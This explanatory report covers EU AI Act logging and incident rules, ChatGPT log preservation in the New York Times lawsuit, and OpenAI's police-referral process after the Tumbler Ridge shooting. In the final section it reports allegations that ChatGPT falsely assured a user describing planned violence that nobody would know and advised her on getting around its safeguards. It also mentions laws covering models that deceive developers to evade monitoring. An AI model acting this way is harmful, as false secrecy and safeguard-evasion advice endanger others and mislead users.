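The logging duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and retention, Annex III uses (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and retention, regulated products (same articles) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
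| Monitoring by providers and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Incident reports for the most capable models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The duty in Article 73 to report incidents with high-risk systems has formally applied since August, but the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. One could argue that Article 73 already binds anyone selling a hiring tool, since the legislators moved other dates but not this one.

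However, the amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date, unless their design changes significantly after it. Every hiring tool on sale in December 2026 is such a system, so its provider probably has no duty to report under Article 73 yet. Special rules apply to some public-sector systems, and public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

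The exemption could last for years. Under the Omnibus, a provider that sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. This rule suits hardware better than LLM products, whose providers often change the underlying LLM or the prompt. It is unclear from the amendments whether replacing one LLM with another is a significant design change, and a provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to argue that it isn't.

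Providers also lack final guidance on Article 73, which the Commission had to issue by August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting form that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, there was still no final version in late July 2026. By then, only a few countries had notified the Commission of their single points of contact for the Act.

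The standards for logging are further along. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes common logging capabilities and an information model for AI systems. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage and out for comment.

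The European draft matters more for compliance with Article 12. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German standards and engineering association VDE, explains that the draft covers how to choose which events to log, what deployers need for monitoring and what the instructions must contain, and that it refers to the ISO standard. If the Commission cites the finished version in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will have to presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Until then, companies can use the drafts as a guide, but they don't get the benefit of that presumption.

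### An employer finds unlawful rejections

Suppose a hotel group in Ireland uses a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. A Dublin software company built the tool on an American developer's LLM and released it in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. Recruiters see the scores and make the final decisions.

On Monday 2 October 2028, an analyst at the hotel group compares the past six months' results. Recruiters rejected 240 of the 300 applicants who had a gap of more than a year in their work history (80%), and 680 of the 1,700 other applicants (40%). The tool had given low scores to most of the applicants with gaps. Many of them were mothers returning to work, and nothing about the jobs justified marking them down. The group's lawyers conclude that the rejections were unlawful sex discrimination.

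| Company | What its logs are likely to hold | How long it must keep them under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel group (deployer) | Scores it received, recruiters' decisions | At least six months |
| Software company (provider) | Model and prompt versions, each request and score | At least six months |
| LLM developer | Prompts and replies | No minimum under Articles 19 and 26 |

The hotel group can see whom its recruiters turned down, and the software company can see which version of the prompt produced the scores. An investigator would need both. If someone was rejected in March, both companies could lawfully have deleted the logs by October. In Ireland, a person normally has six months to bring a discrimination claim, but can get up to twelve with a good reason for the delay, so the logs may be gone before the claim arrives.

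The hotel group must immediately inform the software company, then any distributor and the Irish market surveillance authority. It must also stop using the tool if it has reason to think continued use would put people's rights at risk. If it can't reach the software company, it must do the reporting itself.

The software company now has to find out whether its tool caused the rejections. It might rescore some of the applications with the gaps removed and everything else unchanged. If the scores rise, a causal link is at least reasonably likely and the report is due at once. Otherwise the report is due by Tuesday 17 October at the latest, if the 15 days run from the hotel group's discovery. Counting from the day the software company heard the news would be risky, because the rules refer to the deployer's awareness.

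The report could be due much earlier, by Wednesday 4 October, if the same tool was rejecting mothers in at least three EU countries at the same time, because this could be a widespread infringement. The hotel group sees only its own applicants, so the software company would have to spot the wider pattern through the monitoring that Article 72 requires. It would struggle to do so in two days if it had never compared its customers' results.

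Once the Irish authority receives the report, it must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the rejected applicants about the incident. They should already know that the employer was using AI, and they can ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision, but many will not suspect that anything went wrong.

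If the American developer had itself built and sold the tool, it would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If the hotel group had built its own tool on the LLM, it would be both provider and deployer, and would have to keep both sets of logs and file the report.

If the analyst had made the same discovery in December 2026, the Act's retention rules would not have applied, and its reporting duty probably wouldn't have either. The rejections would still have been unlawful under equality law.

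### Incidents with the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had their own reporting duty since August 2025. It covers models with "systemic risk", a label that applies by default to any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55, quoted by the law firm network act legal in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these developers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

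The Act sets no deadline in days for this, but the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice does. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code allows two days for a first report on disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories keep the records for at least five years. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 and, according to act legal, said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

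If the fault in the hotel group's tool came from the LLM, the American developer might therefore have to file a report in addition to the software company's.

The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act's list of harms. An AI model could break into another company's computers without killing anyone, damaging critical infrastructure or causing serious harm to property. This difference began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026, after hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that senior Commission officials responded by saying developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

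Commentators differ on which incidents must be reported. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI had submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. A developer that is unsure has good reason to report anyway, since filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing and the Commission may ask about the incident later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

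Two American states have passed similar laws for developers of the most capable models, called frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death, other serious harm, breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office |
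| EU, most capable models (with the Code) | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
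| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | 72 hours | State, through an office in its Department of Financial Services |

The state laws are aimed at disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The hotel group's 240 rejections would not be reportable in either state. But California's law, unlike the EU's definition, does not always require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

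There seem to be no official totals yet for reports under any of these laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports or their number, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a low number of known cases means few incidents happen or companies report few of them.

### Objections to the rules

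DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes broad industry criticism of the definition of a serious incident, whose key terms the Act leaves undefined or describes loosely. Article 12 is also vague. One provider could log every prompt and search result while another logged only the time and the final score, and both could believe they had complied.

Leaving the details to standards makes sense, because a single list of what to log would suit uses as different as exam marking and border control badly. The Act's own list for biometric systems, for example, would be useless for job applications. But companies need the standards well before the duty starts. The Omnibus gives the standards bodies another 16 months for Annex III uses.

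More detailed logs might still miss important events. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. The hotel group's log might show a score of 31 and a rejection four seconds later. That would suggest the recruiter never opened the application, but a gap of four minutes would not show that they had read it. Companies could record which pages recruiters open and require a reason for each rejection, but this would mean closer surveillance of staff.

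Cost is another objection, and the EU has partly accepted it. According to the Omnibus, late standards and late national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. It lets small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, use simplified technical documentation, but it does not exempt them from logging. Companies will probably spend more on staff who can interpret the logs and lawyers who can judge within days whether an incident is reportable than on storage. A small software company may find that hard to afford, but without logs it would also be unlikely to find the fault or defend itself successfully in court.

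The conflict with data protection is harder to resolve. EU law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to delete it when they no longer need it. Job applications contain names, work histories and sometimes details of illness. Keeping all of it in a log for six months exposes it to theft and tempts companies to use it for other purposes.

Article 12 of the Act requires a record of events, but the record need not include the full text of every application, and data protection law can override the retention rules. The hotel group could therefore log a pseudonym, the score and the versions of the model and prompt, and keep the applications separately with tighter access controls. But if it deletes the applications early, the software company can no longer rescore them with the gaps removed, a test that might have shown discrimination.

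Detecting discrimination can require an employer to hold more data than it otherwise would. To find out whether a tool disadvantages disabled applicants or an ethnic minority, someone has to know which applicants belong to those groups, and EU law gives such data special protection. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers use this data to detect and correct bias, but only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must restrict access to the data, pseudonymise it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

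## ChatGPT logs in the New York Times lawsuit

In 2025 a federal court in New York faced a conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they trained their models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated those articles word for word. Other news publishers and a group of authors have brought similar claims, which the court handles together. To prove that ChatGPT had copied articles for real users, the publishers needed its conversations, some of which OpenAI was routinely deleting.

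### The order to stop deleting

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI normally erases its own copy within 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers raised these deletions with Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case. Wang asked OpenAI's lawyers to consider a hypothetical user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, then heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. In that scenario, the conversations most useful to the publishers would be among the first deleted.

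On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that it already held tens of billions of conversations, that the deleted ones would add nothing new, and that the engineering work and loss of privacy were out of proportion to any benefit. In *Order* (2025), Wang rejected the objection three days later, partly because OpenAI had not answered the hypothetical. District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

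The publishers also worried that sampling would understate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. The parties planned to estimate this rate from a sample because nobody could read tens of billions of conversations. Suppose one in 100,000 retained chats contains a copied passage, five in 100,000 deleted chats do, and users delete a third of all chats. The true rate is then about 2.3 in 100,000, more than twice what a sample of retained chats would show. OpenAI called such ideas "unsupported speculation", and people certainly delete chats for other reasons, such as an illness or a divorce. Comparing small samples of retained and deleted chats would have tested the assumption. Wang invited the parties to propose a way to do this, but no such comparison seems to be public.

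According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, unless OpenAI had agreed to store none of their data. ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities were exempt. If the shop had built its bot on OpenAI's standard terms, OpenAI would have had to keep the customer's complaint about the kettle as possible evidence in the lawsuit. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, expected that some paying customers might move to other suppliers for this reason.

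OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve ChatGPT logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement filed in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep saving output from accounts linked to about 90 web domains listed by the publishers. Many of the domain names look like those of news sites, so the publishers may have suspected the sites' owners of using ChatGPT to rewrite articles.

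OpenAI says that the stored data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access it. A chat that a user in Ohio deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist, although OpenAI was free to erase a chat deleted by a user in Lyon that same day.

### The sample of 20 million chats

The publishers won the right to read conversations that users had not deleted. Keeping the deleted chats did not give the publishers access to them.

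In May 2024 the publishers asked for logs related to their articles, and OpenAI replied that it could not easily search for them. OpenAI (2025) explained in a filing that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every mention of The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations.

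The parties therefore negotiated over a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million, while OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers accepted OpenAI's offer and in August 2025 picked the conversations from a list of dates and other details that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the sample as a random selection of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary and deleted chats. It therefore could not be used to settle whether people who read articles through ChatGPT were more likely to delete those chats.

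In October the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered instead to search them for agreed search terms and for strings of consecutive words that also appeared in the publishers' articles (n-gram matching), and to hand over the conversations it found. Classifiers would count how many of the remaining conversations concerned news, programming and other topics, without anyone on the publishers' side reading them. The publishers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were related to their works, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million.

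The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy, but this was a weak argument because both sides had already exchanged search terms elsewhere in the case. A better argument is that a search can miss an answer that closely paraphrases an article without naming the newspaper, since the answer might contain neither an agreed term nor a long enough string of matching words.

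### The judges' reasons

Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample in November 2025 and confirmed the decision on 3 December. Chats that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. OpenAI argues in part that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work, which the publishers could test only by looking at ordinary chats. OpenAI's classifiers would have given the publishers totals, but they would have had to trust OpenAI's way of counting.

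Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied Wang on privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying information, and a court order restricting how the parties may use the evidence.

In its December appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the Times had so far succeeded in withholding its staff's conversations with an internal tool built on OpenAI's models. The newspaper had argued that those logs contained confidential journalism. OpenAI's users also had confidential material in their chats, but unlike the Times, they were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI also cited an appeal court ruling that had stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls because the lower court had not limited disclosure to relevant calls.

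Stein rejected the appeal on 5 January 2026. His ruling, quoted in National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), said that ChatGPT's users "voluntarily submitted their communications", unlike people on a tapped phone line, who don't know they are being recorded. Belanger's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026) reported that Stein also found OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method. Wang did not have to explain why she had rejected the search.

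A district judge can overturn a magistrate's order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's finding that Wang's rulings were neither. That standard allowed Stein to leave open whether OpenAI's search would have given the publishers enough. The point that users submitted their chats voluntarily is less convincing for those who chose to share something with OpenAI but not with a newspaper's lawyers.

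### Another 88 million, and a request for sanctions

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, so they are a better place to look for copying. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described the logs as anonymous and recently discovered, and reported that the parties would discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential meeting.

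The publishers also want the court to punish OpenAI for earlier deletions. They allege that OpenAI failed to suspend routine deletion when they sued, and that it destroyed about a third of all user conversations from the following month. They point to two later spikes in deletions as well. OpenAI has replied that the number of conversations was unusually low around New Year and that technical problems caused the spikes. It kept the chats from accounts that the publishers had cited in their complaints, but the publishers consider this preservation selective.

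In July 2026 the publishers filed a new motion for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* summarises its other main allegation, that OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for the publishers' work. The details come from the publishers' description of an OpenAI engineer's testimony in April. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the motion, reports that before the lawsuit OpenAI had allegedly collected about 78 million anonymised conversations to study copying. If so, OpenAI's warnings about the difficulty of preparing a sample were at best incomplete. It is unclear how that collection relates to the 88 million logs.

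These are still one side's allegations. OpenAI did not immediately comment when the motion was filed, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled on sanctions. The main question of fair use was also still open in early November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were waiting for a ruling.

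### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification software removes or masks names, contact details, account numbers and similar items in a conversation, but the remaining text can still identify the writer. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to the school where they teach, in a town of 4,000 people, and mentions that they have just adopted a child. If the town has 40 teachers and one adult in 200 has recently adopted, there is about an 82% chance (0.995<sup>39</sup>) that none of the other 39 teachers has, so anyone who knows the town could probably name the writer.

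OpenAI reminded the court that in 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. The ChatGPT sample is safer in some ways, because only the parties' lawyers and experts may see it, whereas AOL's data was public, and because a random sample of conversations rarely includes one person's whole history. But a single conversation can be far longer and more personal than a search.

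Some text is also private no matter who wrote it. OpenAI told the court that its process was not designed to remove confidential source code, trading strategies or medical details that don't identify anyone. If a company's unreleased code appears in the sample, that code is less secret even if nobody learns the company's name.

Removing more text makes the evidence less useful. According to the Ukrainian account, the publishers say that the sample of 20 million had so many passages blacked out that the court called it unusable. An engineer would have the same difficulty reconstructing the kettle case if the software had masked the price, the date and the product.

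### Retention periods and legal holds

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, 2025). The May order supports this view, because it had no effect on customers whose conversations OpenAI never stored. But a company that stores nothing can't investigate a complaint or meet the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems. Most companies therefore set different retention periods for different kinds of chat. The periods below are those the companies published for consumer accounts in 2025. Companies revise them often, so readers should check the latest version before relying on one.

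| Kind of chat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it; up to five years in training data if the user allows training | 18 months by default; the user can change this |
| Deleted by the user | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Removed from the account, but copies that reviewers have seen stay for up to three years |
| Flagged | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to two years for text, seven for scores | Up to three years if a reviewer has seen it |
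| Rated | No separate period in OpenAI's statement | Up to five years | Up to three years if a reviewer has seen it |

The exceptions to the standard retention period matter more than the period itself. If someone gives Claude a thumbs-down and then deletes the chat, Anthropic may keep a copy for five years. Keeping it is reasonable because engineers can't learn much from a rating without the conversation, but users may not expect it. A company could explain this next to the rating button.

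A legal hold suspends these periods for data that a court case may need. Under US rules, companies are expected to start one when they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, without waiting for a judge's order. If the kettle customer threatened to sue the shop, the shop would have to stop its software from deleting that conversation, the prompt version and the web pages the bot had used. This would be easy if the shop had stored each conversation with its own ID and deletion date. If its system could only switch deletion on or off for everyone, the shop would have to keep every customer's chats.

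Data kept under a legal hold also needs tighter access controls. An engineer looking for faults has no reason to read chats that people thought they had deleted, and a company might be tempted to train on them. OpenAI says it stores this data separately and uses it only to meet legal obligations.

### Deleting a conversation by destroying its key

Deleting a record from the middle of a hash-chained audit trail looks like tampering. Keeping only the hash of the deleted text would preserve the chain, but short texts, like the refund amounts mentioned earlier, would still be easy to guess.

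One solution is to encrypt each conversation under its own random key. The company stores the encrypted text in the log, computes the chain's fingerprints from that text and keeps the keys in a separate system. To delete a conversation, it destroys the key. The chain remains intact because the encrypted text stays in the log, but nobody can read the text.

For example, with the two-digit numbers used earlier, encryption adds the key to a number and keeps the last two digits. The fingerprints again start from 10 and use the remainder after division by 97.

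| Record | Text | Key | Encrypted text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 27 | 68 | 1 |
| 2 | 01 | 52 | 53 | 56 |
| 3 | 60 | 85 | 45 | 19 |

If the shop destroys the second key, the log still contains 53 and all three fingerprints are still correct. But the original could have been 01 with a key of 52, 05 with a key of 48, or any other two-digit number. Real systems use standard ciphers, whose keys are too long to find by trial and error.

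The company should also add an entry to the chain recording when and why the deletion happened, such as a user's request or the end of the retention period. With such entries, OpenAI and the publishers would have had much less to argue about. They could have counted the deletions in the month after the lawsuit began and seen whether users or a technical fault had caused the spikes, although the text would still have been gone.

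With this method, the log still shows when the conversation took place, roughly how long it was and which pseudonymous customer took part. This is fairly harmless for a shop, but for a chatbot that advises people on addiction, even the fact that someone used it is sensitive. Copies are a bigger problem, because destroying the shop's key doesn't delete any text that is also in a staff member's notes, a search log, a training dataset or the model developer's records. If someone forgets to destroy a backup of the key, the conversation in the log can still be read.

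A company also cannot get around a legal hold by destroying encryption keys, because a judge who has ordered it to preserve conversations will not accept a file that nobody can read. The key system must therefore check for holds before it destroys a key. If a user deletes a chat that is under a hold, the company can remove the chat from the user's account, move its key to a store that only the legal team can open, and destroy the key when the hold ends.

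OpenAI said in November 2025 that it was working on encryption on users' devices that would prevent even OpenAI from reading their stored messages. The company would then have much less to give a court, but its staff could not search old chats for signs of danger. OpenAI planned to use automated systems to detect danger and to send only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers.

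## ChatGPT and violent threats: from automatic flag to police referral

In June 2025, OpenAI staff reviewed the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. They banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 its owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she shot dead five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

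In a referral, a company chooses to report a user to the police or another outside body. OpenAI considered making one in June 2025 and decided against it.

### OpenAI's version of events

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system flagged the user's account, and human reviewers then found that she had broken OpenAI's rules and closed it. They did not refer her to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

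OpenAI also has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it did not detect Van Rootselaar's second account. The company discovered that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. In the spring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

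The second account shows the weakness of banning someone without referring them to the police. The company stops seeing what a possibly dangerous person writes, unless it recognises them when they come back, and nobody else has a reason to watch them.

### What plaintiffs and reporters allege

Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district are suing OpenAI and Altman. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Plaintiffs accuse the company of a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026).

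O'Leary's letter confirms that reviewers considered a referral, but not that anyone recommended one. An audit trail of the kind Ojewale and colleagues propose would show whether anyone did.

The plaintiffs' complaints also quote the chats. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in spring 2025 Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. ChatGPT allegedly replied that violent thoughts without any intention to act were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed hers and sometimes thought about acting on them. In other exchanges she mentioned access to firearms, named a shopping mall in Edmonton as a target and wrote that she was going to do it. ChatGPT allegedly assured her that it would not call the police and added, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." This last assurance was untrue, because OpenAI's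 staff can read flagged chats.

If she wrote about the mall before the ban, the reviewers could have seen a target, a means and a stated intention, and OpenAI's claim that it found no credible planning would be hard to defend. If she wrote about it on the second account, the reviewers could not have known about it, and OpenAI's main failure was that it did not recognise a banned user.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also said she disliked the safer answers that followed updates in autumn 2025, wrote that she would use another company's model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

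These figures support OpenAI's claim that its model often behaved well, but they don't support its case on monitoring. Few users can have received 1,800 refusals, so a simple count of refusals per person might have identified her. The figures also don't rule out harmful answers between the refusals. The American magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards.

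### From detection to referral

OpenAI described its process in *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026. The process in June 2025 may have differed in its details.

| Stage | OpenAI's description in April 2026 | Van Rootselaar's account |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching against fingerprints of known material | An automated system detected it |
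| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time | Staff found a violation |
| Deeper investigation | For a limited number of cases, staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria | Unclear |
| Ban | OpenAI closes the account and the user's other accounts, and tries to stop new ones | OpenAI closed the first account and missed the second |
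| Appeal | The user can contest the decision | Unclear |
| Referral | OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others | None before the shooting |

The reviewers' main job is to work out what the user meant. A crime novelist, a student writing about a past school shooting and someone planning one could all send ChatGPT the same sentence. Reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation, and a ban does not rule out a referral. OpenAI does not report most bans for violence to third parties.

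A user who is wrongly banned finds out and can appeal, but OpenAI's post describes no appeal against a police referral. Someone wrongly referred may not learn of it until the police arrive. Telling users in advance would defeat the purpose of a referral when the threat is real, but the company could tell them afterwards if the police found nothing.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced another step before a ban. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user keeps returning to the subject of seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account after several chats end this way. Alerts about self-harm are handled separately and may go to a parent.

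### How OpenAI loosened "imminent and credible"

OpenAI still uses the phrase "imminent and credible", but it has changed what counts as evidence. According to O'Leary's letter, the criteria are now more flexible because a user may be about to carry out an attack without having discussed its target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

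Suppose one user writes that he will shoot his manager at work on Friday with his brother's rifle. Any version of the standard would cover him, because he has named a target, a means and a time. Another user writes over several weeks that she has access to guns, admires people who committed massacres and enjoys imagining herself in their place, but she gives no target or date. A reviewer who looks for a plan will probably close her case, while one who is allowed to weigh the whole pattern could refer it to the police.

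O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police. Nobody outside the company can check this because the detailed criteria are not public. The claim is also easy to make after the shooting. A fair test would give reviewers the June 2025 file mixed with many similar files from people who hurt nobody, without telling them which was which.

O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria after the ban but before the shooting. If so, it could have rechecked cases that its reviewers had considered referring but didn't. The letter doesn't mention such a review. Rechecking every old ban would take a lot of work, but few cases should have come close to a referral, and a company that logs its reviewers' decisions could find them with a single search.

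### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier flags mostly harmless cases (false positives) when its target is rare. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to make the calculation simple.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A classifier flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers then refer 80% of the flagged planners and 0.1% of the flagged harmless users to the police.

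| | Planning violence | Everyone else | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Referred by reviewers | 720 | About 1,000 | 42% |

The classifier flags only one in every 1,000 harmless users, yet more than 99.9% of the people it flags are harmless. The reviewers clear 999 of every 1,000 harmless people they see, but the police would still receive more names of harmless people than of dangerous ones. The system would also miss 280 planners, because the classifier would fail to flag 100 and the reviewers would clear another 180.

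Reviewing a million flags at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people. Reviewers would spend most of that time on people who had done nothing wrong, and a tired reviewer who expects every case to be harmless may dismiss a real threat.

The assumed classifier is also more accurate than the 0.1% rate of wrong flags suggests, because that rate is per user, not per message. If each user sent 1,000 messages and the classifier scored each one separately, with independent errors, it could wrongly flag only about one message in a million to stay at that rate.

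The result depends heavily on how many planners there are. If there were 100 instead of 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, the police would get 72 correct names and still about 1,000 wrong ones. This is also the number a company is least able to measure. It learns about the people it missed only if they later appear in the news or a police request, as Van Rootselaar did.

A further stage of review can greatly reduce the number of harmless users referred to the police. If specialists looked again at the 1,720 cases, kept 95% of the real planners and cleared 90% of the harmless users, they would refer 684 real planners and 100 harmless users. This is the argument for the deeper investigation in OpenAI's process, though the company has not shown that its specialists are this accurate.

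### What the count of 200 referrals leaves out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). According to O'Leary's letter, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If it has 500 million, 200 referrals would be one for every 2.5 million users, a far lower rate than in the example above. OpenAI may be applying a stricter threshold than the imaginary company, or fewer people planning violence may reveal it to a chatbot than the example assumes.

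The count alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to a particular person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not give the number of users or conversations involved. Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell whether the looser criteria have led to more referrals.

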